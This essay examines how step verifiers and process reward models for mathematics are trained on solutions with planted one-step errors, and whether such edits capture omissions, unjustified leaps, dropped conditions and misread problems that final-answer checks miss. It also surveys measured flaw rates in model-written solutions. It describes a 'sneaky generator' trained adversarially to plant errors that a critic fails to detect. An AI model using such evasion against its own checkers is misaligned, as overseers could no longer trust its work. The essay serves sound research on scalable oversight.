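# Omissions, unjustified leaps and misread problems in verifier training with planted one-step errors

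## Step verifiers, planted errors and failures without a single wrong step

A step verifier is a language model that reads a maths problem and a proposed solution split into steps, then either judges each step or identifies the first wrong one. Developers use step verifiers to pick the best of several solutions from another model, to guide that model's search as it works, and to supply rewards when training it. An outcome reward model is simpler and judges a solution only by its final answer. This is easy when the correct answer is known, but Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that it misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. It also doesn't suit proofs, because they have no final answer to check.

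Scalable oversight is the effort to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check, which is now a practical problem in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete certificates from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, for 42% of them, which left the rest to human readers. Experts are scarce, and first impressions can mislead. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), an account of ten attempts at research-level problems, reports that the company first thought one proof was likely correct but changed its mind after outside mathematicians commented.

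### What goes in and what comes out

A step verifier always takes a problem and a numbered list of steps as input, but its output varies. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a method for producing training labels without human annotators, the verifier takes a problem q and a solution s = (s₁, …, sₙ). It returns a list of verdicts v = (v₁, …, vₙ), each "correct" or "incorrect", followed by a yes or no on the whole solution. One variant adds a written rationale for each step.

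A process reward model (PRM) is a step verifier that gives each step a numerical score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t)),

where x is the problem, f is the trained network and σ squeezes the network's output into a number between 0 and 1. In this basic form the network sees the problem and the steps up to t, and nothing after them. Training pushes the score towards 1 on steps with the label "correct" and towards 0 on the others. To get one number for a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues treat each score as the probability that the step is correct and multiply. Five steps at 0.95 each give about 0.77; if one of them drops to 0.10, the product falls to about 0.08. So one bad step is enough to sink a solution, which is the intention. A step that the solver never wrote contributes no factor at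 all.

A critic is a model that explains in words what is wrong with a solution. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic for computer code. It takes a question and an answer and attaches comments to quoted passages of the answer. For mathematics, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, argue that a verifier trained only on correctness labels gives scores but no feedback that a solver could use.

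The border between PRMs and critics is not sharp. Zheng and colleagues describe "generative" PRMs, which first write a critique of a step and then turn it into a score, often by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and to "no". Still, the form of the output matters for the failures discussed below. A critic can, at least in principle, remark that a case is missing, because a sentence about an absent case does not need a step to hang on. (If the format ties every comment to a quotation, as in the code critic, some of that freedom goes.)

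PRMs and critics can both learn from solutions with a first-error label, which gives the number of the earliest wrong step or says that there is none. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used an early version of this label. Annotators read a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, then marked the first step with a "major mistake", meaning that the step was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. Steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

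In *ProcessBench*, a test set of solutions with expert annotations, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask only for the index of the earliest error, or −1 if every step is correct. They do this because the steps after an error can be hard to label. If a step gives x = 2 where it should give x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number, so an annotator could justify marking those steps correct or incorrect.

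People do not fully agree on when an omission makes a step wrong, although labels of this kind assume that they do. The ProcessBench instructions count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) take their labels from Lean instead. A model writes each step of a proof in both prose and Lean's formal language. The first formal step to fail for a reason that a second model classes as mathematical marks the first error in the prose. The researchers note that a true but poorly justified step can therefore get a different label than it would under the ProcessBench rule.

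### Planted errors

Step labels from people are expensive. PRM800K, the data set that Lightman and colleagues released, contains about 800,000 of them, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Chen and colleagues add that finding a strong model's mistakes takes expertise, that annotations of one model's mistakes may not suit its successors, and that labeling is hard to automate because intermediate steps have no answer key.

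Planting errors avoids most of these problems. The developer takes a solution known to be correct, rewrites one step so that it is wrong, and records that step's number as the first-error label. Nobody has to search for the error, and because the earlier steps are unchanged, there is no earlier mistake for an annotator to have missed. The label is therefore certain, or nearly certain, and it takes little human effort to produce because a model can do the rewriting.

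Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, state the recipe formally. They start from a correct chain of steps C⁺ and build a corrupted chain C⁻ with its first error at position k. Three conditions hold:

- Before position k, the steps of C⁻ are identical to those of C⁺.
- At position k, the step of C⁻ does not follow from what precedes it.
- After position k, the steps are computed afresh, as if the corrupted step were true.

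A second stage translates their chains from symbolic logic into ordinary language. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) applies a looser version of this method to school and competition mathematics. A model inserts a mistake at one step, and the reasoning continues from there to a final answer. Each training example includes the problem, the correct solution, the flawed solution, and the mistake's location and type.

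The method has also been used on code. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it "bug injection" and credits it to McAleese and colleagues, whose contractors inserted bugs into programs and described each one as if they had found it in review. Anyone grading a critique of such a program then knows at least one bug it should mention.

Chen and colleagues use the narrowest form, a one-step edit, which rewrites a single step and leaves the problem and the earlier steps unchanged. Their "sneaky generator" model receives a problem, a partial solution and the last correct step. It chooses one of five predefined types of error and rewrites the step to contain it. A critic then examines the result. If the critic finds the error, it receives a reward of +1 and the generator receives −1. If the critic misses the error, the rewards are reversed, so the generator learns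 to plant errors that are harder to detect.

Planting an error makes it only nearly certain that the step is wrong, because a model told to spoil a step may just rephrase it. Chen and colleagues test for this by having the model that wrote the solution finish it many times from the original step and from the edited one. They keep the pair only if the original leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the edited step never does. Chi and Wang can use a stricter test because their steps are symbolic. For most error types, a prover checks whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, and they discard the example if it does. Because the prover checks whether the step follows rather than whether the edit ruins the outcome, a true but unsupported step could count as an error in this test and do no harm in Chen and colleagues' test.

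Recipes also differ in how they treat the steps after the edited one. Chi and Wang recompute them, while Chen and colleagues cut the solution off at the edited step. A developer could also leave the later steps unchanged, but they may then no longer fit the edited step.

In all of these variants, the error appears in the text at a numbered position. Chi and Wang concede that their templates may not cover the range of errors in open-ended reasoning. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the work on the code critic, acknowledges more specifically that the project dealt with errors "that can be pointed out in one place", while real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer.

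### One problem and five faulty solutions

A small algebra problem is enough to show the difficulty. Find all x ≥ 5 with x + 7 = (x − 5)². A correct solution has five steps:

1. Expand the square: x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25.
2. Collect the terms: x² − 11x + 18 = 0.
3. Factor: x = 2 or x = 9.
4. The condition x ≥ 5 rules out 2.
5. The answer is 9.

Both roots satisfy the equation. At x = 2, the left side is 9 and the right side is (−3)², which is also 9. Checking the algebra therefore cannot rule out 2. Only step 4 does, and it depends on the wording of the problem as well as on step 3.

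A planted sign error in step 2, made when moving x across the equation, turns −11x into −9x, so the step reads x² − 9x + 18 = 0. If the later steps are regenerated, step 3 gives x = 3 or x = 6, step 4 rules out 3, and the answer is 6. The first-error label is 2, and anyone can confirm it by comparing step 2 with step 1. If the later steps are left unchanged, step 3 still gives 2 and 9, which are not the roots of the altered equation, and the solution reaches the right answer despite a visible inconsistency between steps 2 and 3.

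Models that solve problems on their own can also go wrong in ways that look quite different. Here are four, on the same problem.

| Failure | What the solution contains | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped justification | Steps 1 to 3, then the answer; step 4 is missing | 9 |
| Unverified assumption | x is taken to be an integer; 5, 6, 7 and 8 fail, 9 works | 9 |
| Dropped condition | Steps 1 to 3, then both roots as the answer; step 4 is missing | 2 and 9 |
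| Misread problem | Steps 1 to 3, then the condition, read as x ≤ 5, rules out 9 | 2 |

Two of the four reach the right answer, so a check of final answers lets them through.

Every line of the solution with the skipped justification is true, but the solution never gives the reason for discarding 2. This is an omission, which means that something the argument needs appears nowhere in it. In a problem this small, a reader supplies the reason without noticing, and a lenient annotator would report no error. In a long proof, the missing reasoning can be the hard part. The claim that follows is then an unjustified leap, because the preceding steps do not establish it and it is not obvious.

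The solver who tries integers does the arithmetic correctly (at x = 8 the two sides are 15 and 9, and at x = 9 both are 16). But the problem doesn't require x to be an integer, and the solution doesn't rule out another answer above 9. The search succeeded only because the answer happened to be a whole number. If x + 7 were replaced with x + 8, the only solution from 5 upwards would be (11 + √53)/2, about 9.14, which a search through whole numbers would never find.

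The solution that drops a condition omits the same step as the one that skips a justification, but here the omission changes the answer. The first-error label can only go on the last step, which gives 2 and 9 as the answer, because steps 1 to 3 match the correct solution word for word. Both numbers do solve the equation, but the solution never uses one of the problem's requirements, and a PRM can score that omission only at the final step.

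In the misread-problem example, the reasoning is valid throughout if the question is which x ≤ 5 satisfy the equation. An annotator who has the original problem can label step 4 as the error, because that step applies the wrong condition. A verifier that only checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, and assumes the solver's version of the condition is correct, will find no error. Formal proof has a similar weakness. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October 2026, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements behind OpenAI's Lean certificates matched the original problems.

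Can an edit to one step of a correct solution represent failures like these four? And do verifiers trained on such edits catch these failures when they occur in a model's genuine attempt to solve a problem?

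## What a one-step edit can and cannot produce

Asking whether an edit can represent a failure is really asking three questions:

- Can an annotator attach the failure to a numbered step?
- Can a developer produce it by changing one step of a correct solution?
- Would the product look like what models write when they go wrong on their own?

A failure can have an obvious line to label even though no one-line edit produces it. In the solution that drops the condition x ≥ 5, the obvious line to label is the last, which gives both 2 and 9. But no change to a single line of the correct solution produces the flawed solution.

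### Making the four failures

The correct solution to the algebra problem (find all x ≥ 5 with x + 7 = (x − 5)²) has five steps: expand the square, collect the terms, find the roots 2 and 9, rule out 2 because x ≥ 5, and give the answer 9. The number of steps that must change depends on the failure. The counts below come from working through this one problem by hand, not from a published data set.

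A developer can remove the justification with one change, either by deleting step 4 or by rewriting it as "so only 9 remains", which keeps five steps but gives no reason.

Misreading the problem takes two changes, because step 4 has to rule out 9 (on the ground that x ≤ 5) and step 5 has to give 2. If only step 4 changes, the solution rules out 9 and then gives it as the answer, a contradiction that a verifier can find without looking at the problem. Dropping the condition also takes two changes, because step 4 has to be deleted and step 5 has to list both roots. Deleting step 4 alone produces the skipped justification again, and changing step 5 alone produces a solution that rules out 2 and then includes it.

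The unverified assumption requires the most changes. A solver who tries whole numbers never expands the square or factors anything, so all four steps before the answer must be removed. One edit can plant a smaller version of the same fault. For example, step 3 could become "x is a whole number, so it divides 18, and of 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 18 only 2 and 9 work". Steps 4 and 5 would still follow. But a reader can easily repair this gap, because a quadratic has at most two roots. To repair the full whole-number search, a reader would have to solve the problem again.

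If the later steps are regenerated, the misread problem needs only one edit, at step 4. The whole-number search also needs only one, at step 1, although almost nothing of the original solution remains. The dropped condition is harder to produce. The natural edit changes step 4 to "both values satisfy the equation", which is true, so a model that continues from there and can see the problem may well apply the condition after all and answer 9. The developer has to tell it to keep ignoring x ≥ 5. Even then, the label is off by one step, because the edit is at step 4 and the first wrong claim is at step 5.

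Inserting a step has little effect because an extra line cannot remove a justification from the solution. For example, adding "x must be a whole number" before step 1 introduces an unverified assumption, but no later step uses it.

Changing the problem while leaving the solution alone is the only operation that produces all four failures exactly. Each flawed solution correctly solves some similar problem. For example, going straight from the roots 2 and 9 to the answer 9 is fine if the problem asks for the largest x, and the whole-number search is fine if the problem asks for the smallest whole number from 5 upwards.

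| Operation | Skipped justification | Unverified assumption | Dropped condition | Misread problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite one step, keep the rest | Yes, at step 4 | Mild form only, at step 3 | No, two steps must change | No, two steps must change |
| Delete one step | Yes, step 4 | No | No, the answer must change too | No |
| Insert one step | No | Only as a line that no later step uses | No | No |
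| Rewrite one step, regenerate the rest | Yes, at step 4 | Yes, from step 1 on | Yes, if the new steps also ignore the condition | Yes, at step 4 |
| Alter the problem, keep the solution | Yes, if it was "find the largest x" | Yes, if it was "find the smallest whole number x ≥ 5" | Yes, if it was "find all x" | Yes, if it was "find all x ≤ 5" |

If the edit changes the problem instead of a step, somebody still has to find the first step that the new wording makes incorrect, because there is no edited step whose number can serve as the label.

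Deleting a step can also make later steps false, which the algebra problem is too short to show. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to alter correct solutions to word problems, with a rule for each of nine error types. In one example, Tony takes 2 hours to walk to the store on Sunday and 24 minutes to run there on each of two weekdays, and the solution converts the 2 hours to 120 minutes before adding. The "missing step" rule deletes the conversion and makes later steps use the unconverted number. The total becomes 2 + 24 + 24 = 50, and the average drops from 56 minutes to 16.6. The altered solution now has an error at an obvious step, where it adds hours to minutes. This is very different from the skipped justification, in which every line is true.

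### Leaps between neighboring steps

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on repairing incomplete solutions in training data, gives a formal definition of a leap. It writes a solution as a chain (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ), where s₀ is the question. A function V takes two adjacent steps and returns True if the move from one to the next is sound and detailed enough. There is a leap between s_k and s_{k+1} wherever

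V(s_k, s_{k+1}) = False.

The definition also covers the repair, which is one or more consecutive missing steps that make V true between every pair of adjacent steps. In the solution with the skipped justification, V is false between "x = 2 or x = 9" and "the answer is 9", and the original step 4 is the repair. The paper's training set, ScaleQM+, comes from deleting steps.

V checks only two steps at a time, so it can miss errors such as a misread problem. For example, the step from "x = 2 or x = 9" to "the condition x ≤ 5 rules out 9" is valid if the problem states that condition. The sentence that would show otherwise is in s₀, which is outside the pair V checks.

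Another blind spot is valid steps that the solver never shows to be compatible. Suppose a solver must find the smallest value of (x + 1/x) + (x + 4/x) for positive x. The solver shows that the first bracket is at least 2 and can equal 2, then that the second is at least 4 and can equal 4, and concludes that the smallest value is 6. Both bounds are right, but the first bracket equals 2 only at x = 1 and the second equals 4 only at x = 2, so the sum never reaches 6. Its minimum is 2√10, about 6.32. The conclusion depends on both earlier steps, and V receives only one of them.

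A case that no step mentions can slip through as well. Suppose the question is which remainders a square number can leave on division by 4, and the solution runs:

1. Let n = 2k.
2. Then n² = 4k².
3. So n² leaves remainder 0.
4. So the only possible remainder is 0.

The argument omits odd numbers (3² = 9 leaves remainder 1). The last two lines look fine together because the restriction to even n was made in step 1. Step 1 is not wrong when it appears, since starting with the even numbers is sensible.

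A wider test closes these holes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, count a solution's reasoning as correct only if every step follows from the problem P and all the steps before it. Their V equals 1 for a step that follows and 0 for one that does not, and the verdict on the whole solution S is a product:

Correctness(S | P) = V(s₁ | P) × V(s₂ | P, s₁) × … × V(sₙ | P, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁).

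If a verifier checks each step against the problem and all the earlier steps, the misreading fails at step 4, the false minimum fails where the solver combines the two bounds, and the remainder argument fails at its last line.

### The case that one step is enough

The product formula implies that every solution that fails the test has a step to label. At least one factor must be 0, and the step with the first 0 is the first unsupported claim, so it gets the label.

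Annotators can attribute an error to a specific step even when the error is a missing case. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test set of annotated solutions to open-ended competition problems, includes a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that splits a number into a whole part m and a remainder β. The proof covers odd m with β of at least 2/3 but omits even m with β below 1/3. The annotators marked the step that makes the split as incomplete. In a second example, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input, and the annotators marked that step too. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted both steps. The second failure is also easy to plant with a one-step edit, because a developer only has to rewrite the proof step to check one value.

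The argument applies to producing failures as well as labeling them. If a solution's first unsupported claim is at step k, the k − 1 steps before it are sound, so some correct solution begins with exactly those steps, even if it then ignores them and starts over. If step k of that correct solution is replaced with the faulty step and everything after it is regenerated, the result can be the flawed solution, word for word. So every solution that has a first unsupported claim is a one-step edit of some correct solution, provided that the later steps may change. This follows from the definitions and fits the three conditions that Chi and Wang set for a corrupted chain. Such edits can therefore, in principle, produce omissions and misreadings.

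What counts as a "step" also depends on how someone chose to divide the solution. If the last two lines of the algebra solution were a single line, "x ≥ 5 rules out 2, so the answer is 9", then dropping the condition would be an ordinary one-step edit. Published data sets do split and join text this way. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had a model redivide the solutions because the original line breaks gave steps of very uneven size. Guo and colleagues join a step of fewer than 12 tokens to the next one. The number of coordinated changes a failure requires therefore depends on the segmentation as well as on the failure itself.

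This argument shows that a suitable edit exists, not that a developer's recipe would find it. For the whole-number search, k is 1 and the edit replaces nearly the whole solution. For the missing case in the Claude Sonnet 4 proof, the developer would start from a proof that covers both cases, narrow the sentence that sets up the split, and have a model write the rest without addressing the gap. Without regeneration, the developer would also have to delete every step of the second case. An instruction to spoil one line does not particularly steer a generator toward either edit.

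Other flawed solutions contain no unsupported claim. For example, "At x = 9 both sides equal 16, so 9 is a solution" follows entirely from the problem, and the product is 1, but the problem asked for all solutions. An annotator can still find an unsupported claim by reading the last line as a claim to have answered the question in full. The ProcessBench instructions allow this reading, since they list missing conditions and constraints among "completeness errors". But it puts the label on the final step regardless of what is missing or where it should have appeared.

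The delay matters for a verifier that, like a basic PRM, judges a solution as it unfolds. One prompt in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions, gives a language model the same task. The model sees the steps up to the current one and has to judge whether that step introduces the first genuine error. A fair verifier has to accept "let n = 2k" at that point, because the solution may still cover odd numbers. The omission becomes an error only when the solution draws its conclusion without them, and by then a search that relies on the verifier has already followed the path to its end.

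### When a gap is a fault

The whole argument depends on the word "unsupported", which has no fixed meaning when the claim is true. All readers would agree that an altered coefficient is wrong, but a strict marker would call "So only 9 remains" a gap, while most other people would find it sensible.

Philosophers of mathematics have tried to say what a gap is. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, sorts gaps by what the author of a proof had in mind. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, quotes and refines the definitions:

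- An inferential gap occurs when the sequence of statements that the author has in mind is not a proof.
- An enthymematic gap occurs when the author has a proof in mind but does not write all of it down.
- An untraversed gap occurs when the author has not tried to verify directly that every statement follows from earlier ones by basic inferences.

In Hamami's account, an enthymematic gap omits only what readers can easily reconstruct from shared background knowledge, and the omission helps them see the main idea. This is the clearest case of an acceptable gap. An inferential gap is a fault because a reader who tries to fill it as the author intended will fail.

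Planted and natural gaps differ in a way that the text alone may not show. When a developer deletes a step from a correct solution, the developer has a copy of the missing reason. The result is close to an enthymematic gap, although the missing step may be harder to reconstruct than Hamami's definition allows. When a model goes straight to a conclusion, it may have no argument for it, or only a false one. This hardly matters in the algebra problem. In a long proof, a natural leap may conceal a false lemma or several pages of work, but a deletion conceals only something true that fitted into a step. The definition in *Mind the Gap* has the same limit, because it requires that the missing steps exist and join up. A verifier trained only on deletions would see many gaps of the kind that mathematicians tolerate but none of the kind that invalidates a proof. This is a deduction about what the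 data contain, not a measured effect on a verifier.

Hamami considers three ways of using formal logic as the missing standard for what counts as a gap, and accepts none of them. The first requires an explicit formal derivation for every inference, which would make almost every ordinary proof full of gaps. The second requires only that a derivation exists, so far too little would count as a gap. Hamami's example is the prime number theorem, which has a formal proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. By this standard, someone could write down the axioms, state the theorem as the next line and have a gapless proof. The third requires that somebody could routinely write out the derivation. Hamami rejects this as underdetermined rather than inadequate, because formalizing an ordinary proof is almost never routine and "routinely" has no precise meaning here.

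Automatic checks on planted errors also miss skipped justifications if they require only that a derivation exists. A prover given the roots from step 3 and the condition from the problem will confirm that x = 9 follows, so the step passes even though its justification is missing. Such a check can certify that a planted claim is false or does not follow, but not that a true claim needed more explanation.

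That leaves the judgment of some community of readers, and standards differ between communities. Hamami notes that inferences from diagrams were valid in Euclid's geometry and count as gaps today. Specialists working at the same time also disagree. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* draws on 95 interviews with mathematics journal editors and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. It describes disputes over whether an argument is a proof at all, and in particular whether it has substantial gaps.

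Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran into the same difficulty with a language model as the verifier. Their prompt separates critical errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. The verifier ignores steps that depend on a critical error, but after a gap it assumes the conclusion is true and continues. Huang and Yang found that it seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that "are not really gaps for mathematicians". They add that minor gaps may not even be well defined, because readers can disagree about whether an argument is incomplete or just concise. These are impressions from long use, and they did not measure the verifier's accuracy. Still, their two categories record a distinction that a first-error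 label cannot, because an annotator who can give only the number of the first wrong step must either count a gap as an error or ignore it.

So planting a gap does not settle its label in the way that planting a sign error does. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of how much experts can disagree. They took reference proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors, such as lemmas applied without justification, to bring each proof down to a target grade between 0 and 7. Two annotators then graded the 48 results. They gave the same grade in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%. For a second set, in which a model planted the errors, two experts agreed exactly on 51% of a sample of 50 and never differed by more than a point. However, an eight-point scale leaves more room for disagreement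 than a choice between right and wrong, and not all the errors were gaps.

This may partly explain why annotators disagreed over ProcessBench labels. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because no three annotators agreed, even with up to five per solution. But they attribute the disagreement mostly to hard problems, and their figures do not separate omissions from other errors.

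### What a changed-answer filter discards

When labels are uncertain, a developer can keep only the edits shown to do harm. Chen and colleagues do this by dropping any edited step from which a solver still reaches the right answer.

The five error types defined for their generator cover much more than arithmetic. One is "Misunderstanding the Conditions", with examples that include using an incomplete condition and misinterpreting what the problem requires. Another is "Incorrect Approach", whose only example is an incomplete solution.

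The filter narrows this range. If an edit changes step 4 of the algebra solution to "so only 9 remains", nearly every continuation will answer 9, so the filter drops the edit. It also drops the version of step 3 that assumes x is a whole number, for the same reason. The misreading x ≤ 5 survives only if the solver never rereads the problem and corrects the mistake. The filter's rule alone therefore excludes the two of the four failures that have the right final answer, however often the generator produces them.

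The rule is still reasonable. Without an agreed standard for gaps, the easiest way to show that an edit did any damage is to check whether the solution no longer reaches the correct answer. Chen and colleagues get reliable labels but leave out harmless gaps. A developer who wants to include those gaps has to use human judgment to label them or accept noisier labels.

Their critic is also unlikely to learn about omissions from its initial training examples. The prompt used to tidy up its example critiques says that the partial solution "may be incomplete, which is not an error type", and asks for a judgment on the last step only. This is sensible for a critic that reads solutions cut off in the middle, because being unfinished doesn't make a solution wrong. But it also instructs the model writing the examples to ignore anything missing until a step depends on it.

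### Misreadings that leave no trace in the solution

Unlike the label for a gap, the label for a misreading does not depend on a standard of rigor. If the condition in the problem is x ≥ 5 and the solution uses x ≤ 5, anyone who compares the two will agree that this is a misreading, but the verifier does have to make that comparison.

Models seem to locate misreadings of a problem too late in the solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) compares the step that models name as the first error in a student's solution with the true one, and divides the difference by the solution's length. When the student had misunderstood the question, the models chose a step much later than the actual error. They did not do this for calculation and unit-conversion mistakes. A misreading may not look wrong until its consequences do, but the comparison does not test this explanation, and students may misread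 problems differently from models.

A planted misreading can be much easier to find than a real one. To imitate a solver who takes a number incorrectly from the question, Li and colleagues change the number in one step and keep every other step that refers to it correct. In the problem about Tony, who runs at 10 miles per hour to a store 4 miles away, one line of the altered solution gives the running time as 4/10 = 0.4 hours, and the next gives it as 4/20 = 0.2 hours. A solver who had really misread the speed would have used 20 both times. A verifier can find the planted error by comparing the two lines, so training on such items won't necessarily teach it to consult the problem. If the developer regenerates the whole solution from the misread number, or alters the problem and keeps a finished solution, the lines are consistent, and the verifier has to check them against the problem to find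 the error.

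## What goes wrong in solutions that models write themselves

Omissions and misreadings are hard to plant with a one-step edit, but this matters only if models make these errors in their own solutions. Several groups have read unaltered model solutions to find out. Their figures for how often solutions fail are much more reliable than their figures for the causes.

### Correct answers with flawed steps

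ProcessBench, the test set by Zheng and colleagues, contains 3,400 such solutions, written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from four public collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to olympiad level). Annotators looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. They had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, had to pass an exam first, and could consult a reference solution.

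The instructions for ProcessBench's annotators list mathematical errors such as wrong calculations, logical errors such as unwarranted assumptions, conceptual errors such as misunderstanding the problem, and completeness errors (missing conditions or justifications). In principle, this list covers all four failures in the x ≥ 5 problem, but the annotators recorded only the number of the step with the error. Zheng and colleagues did not require them to record its type, because they considered deliberate categorization intractable. A verifier's ProcessBench score therefore combines its results on sign errors, missing cases and misread problems, which cannot be separated using the labels.

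Some of the errors are just like planted ones. In one problem, the task is to find the whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and answers 28 instead of 152. A developer could produce the same error by rewriting one line of a correct solution and regenerating the rest.

Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect final answers, so the overall share of flawed solutions reflects that sampling choice. The share of flawed solutions among those with correct final answers is more informative.

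| Collection | Correct answers sampled | With a flawed step | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

(The agreement column for flawed solutions also includes those with incorrect answers.)

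The share of flawed solutions rose with difficulty for every solver, and no solver was much worse than the rest. These solvers date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date as a measure of what models can do. They still show that checking final answers can let through many flawed solutions when the problems are hard for the solver. It is unknown how many of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions had a gap or an unchecked assumption. Some may have had an ordinary slip that didn't change the answer.

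Annotator agreement also falls as difficulty increases. The percentages in the table exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded for lack of agreement, so agreement across all the solutions the annotators read must have been lower.

Agreement here means naming the same step, which is harder for omissions than for false statements. Suppose a proof leaves out a case. One annotator marks the line that sets up the cases and another marks the conclusion that needed all of them, so their labels disagree even though both found the omission. If this happened often, discarding solutions over such disagreements removed more omissions than sign errors, and ProcessBench contains fewer omissions than the models wrote. Nobody can check this from the published labels.

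Zheng and colleagues also discarded a smaller group of solutions that may have included misread problems. These solutions had a wrong final answer, but the annotators found no wrong step. A solution that misread the problem and then reasoned correctly could fit this description if the annotator followed the reasoning without rereading the problem. Such cases made up less than 1%, mostly at olympiad level, so the loss was small even if all of them were misreadings.

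In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo and colleagues did record types of error. They had two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, attempt 204 problems from Chinese and international olympiads and an online collection. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning in three rounds, with a different annotator each time. Of the 146 problems with a final answer, the models got 117 right (80.1%), but the annotators found the reasoning sound in only 58 (39.7%), so about half of the correct answers came with a faulty argument. On the 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models gave 13 correct answers, none with sound reasoning.

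The annotators sorted the flawed solutions into five categories. "Logical fallacies" made up 59.8% and "solution by guess" 34.1%. Calculation errors, which are among the easiest to plant, made up only about 6% even when combined with mishandled inequalities and circular arguments.

This doesn't show that omissions were common, because "logical fallacies" is the category for errors that fit nowhere else. It could include a missing case, a dropped condition or a plainly invalid deduction. "Guessing" is a more specific category, covering solutions that rely on particular examples or an unproven pattern. The search through whole numbers in the x ≥ 5 problem is an example of guessing.

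Among stronger solvers, how often a correct answer comes with a valid proof seems to vary a great deal from model to model. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade the reasoning behind correct answers to 112 problems from recent answer-only competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores for final answers, but when the graders also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its score and o3 almost 30%.

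### What graders find in failed proofs

When a problem asks for a proof, a correct final answer can't hide flawed reasoning. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *Right Is Not Enough*, tested ten models on 200 proof problems, from middle school to undergraduate level, with one attempt at each. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each proof and marked which of ten failure modes it contained, and could mark more than one. Accuracy ranged from 14% for o1 and an early DeepSeek-R1 to 59.5% for a later Gemini 2.5 Pro preview.

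Four failure modes dominated for all ten models:

- A logic violation is a deduction that breaks the rules of logic or algebra.
- A hidden assumption is the use of a theorem or operation whose conditions the proof has not established, such as swapping a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence.
- A vague argument relies on intuition, a picture or the word "obvious" where the proof needs a justification.
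- An incomplete proof lacks an essential part. For example, it may show that a condition is sufficient but not that it is necessary.

Hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs are defined by something missing from the proof, so unlike logic violations, they need not involve a false or invalid line. As the problems got harder, logic violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs made up a larger share of the failures, and hidden assumptions a slightly smaller one. The closest match to a misread problem is what the researchers call a transformation error, in which the proof replaces the target statement with a weaker or different one. Transformation errors were among the less common failures, as were case analyses that miss a case.

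A model that writes a vague argument might be able to supply the missing reason but leave it out. Guo, Liu and colleagues tested this with a prompt that required full rigor at every step and a proof of every non-trivial theorem. Doubao-1.5 improved from 24.5% to 28%, o4-mini went from 21% to 20.5%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 37% to 32.5%. If the models had only been leaving out arguments they could supply, the prompt should have helped more. This evidence is weak because each model had one attempt per problem, and because the prompt made the task harder by requiring proofs of theorems the models might otherwise have just cited.

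People also graded 240 of the proofs as pass or fail, and their verdicts correlated with the judge's at 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Where they differed, the judge tended to be too strict. It would mark a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof used the theorem correctly, which inflates the count for one of the four leading failure modes. The reported agreement covers only the overall verdict, so the breakdown by failure mode depends on one model's classifications.

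The Open Proof Corpus has far more human grading. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems, most of them from high-school olympiads. Thirteen judges, who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, marked 43% of the proofs correct. That rate partly reflects the choice of problems, since the team aimed for about 50% and added harder problems when the models did too well.

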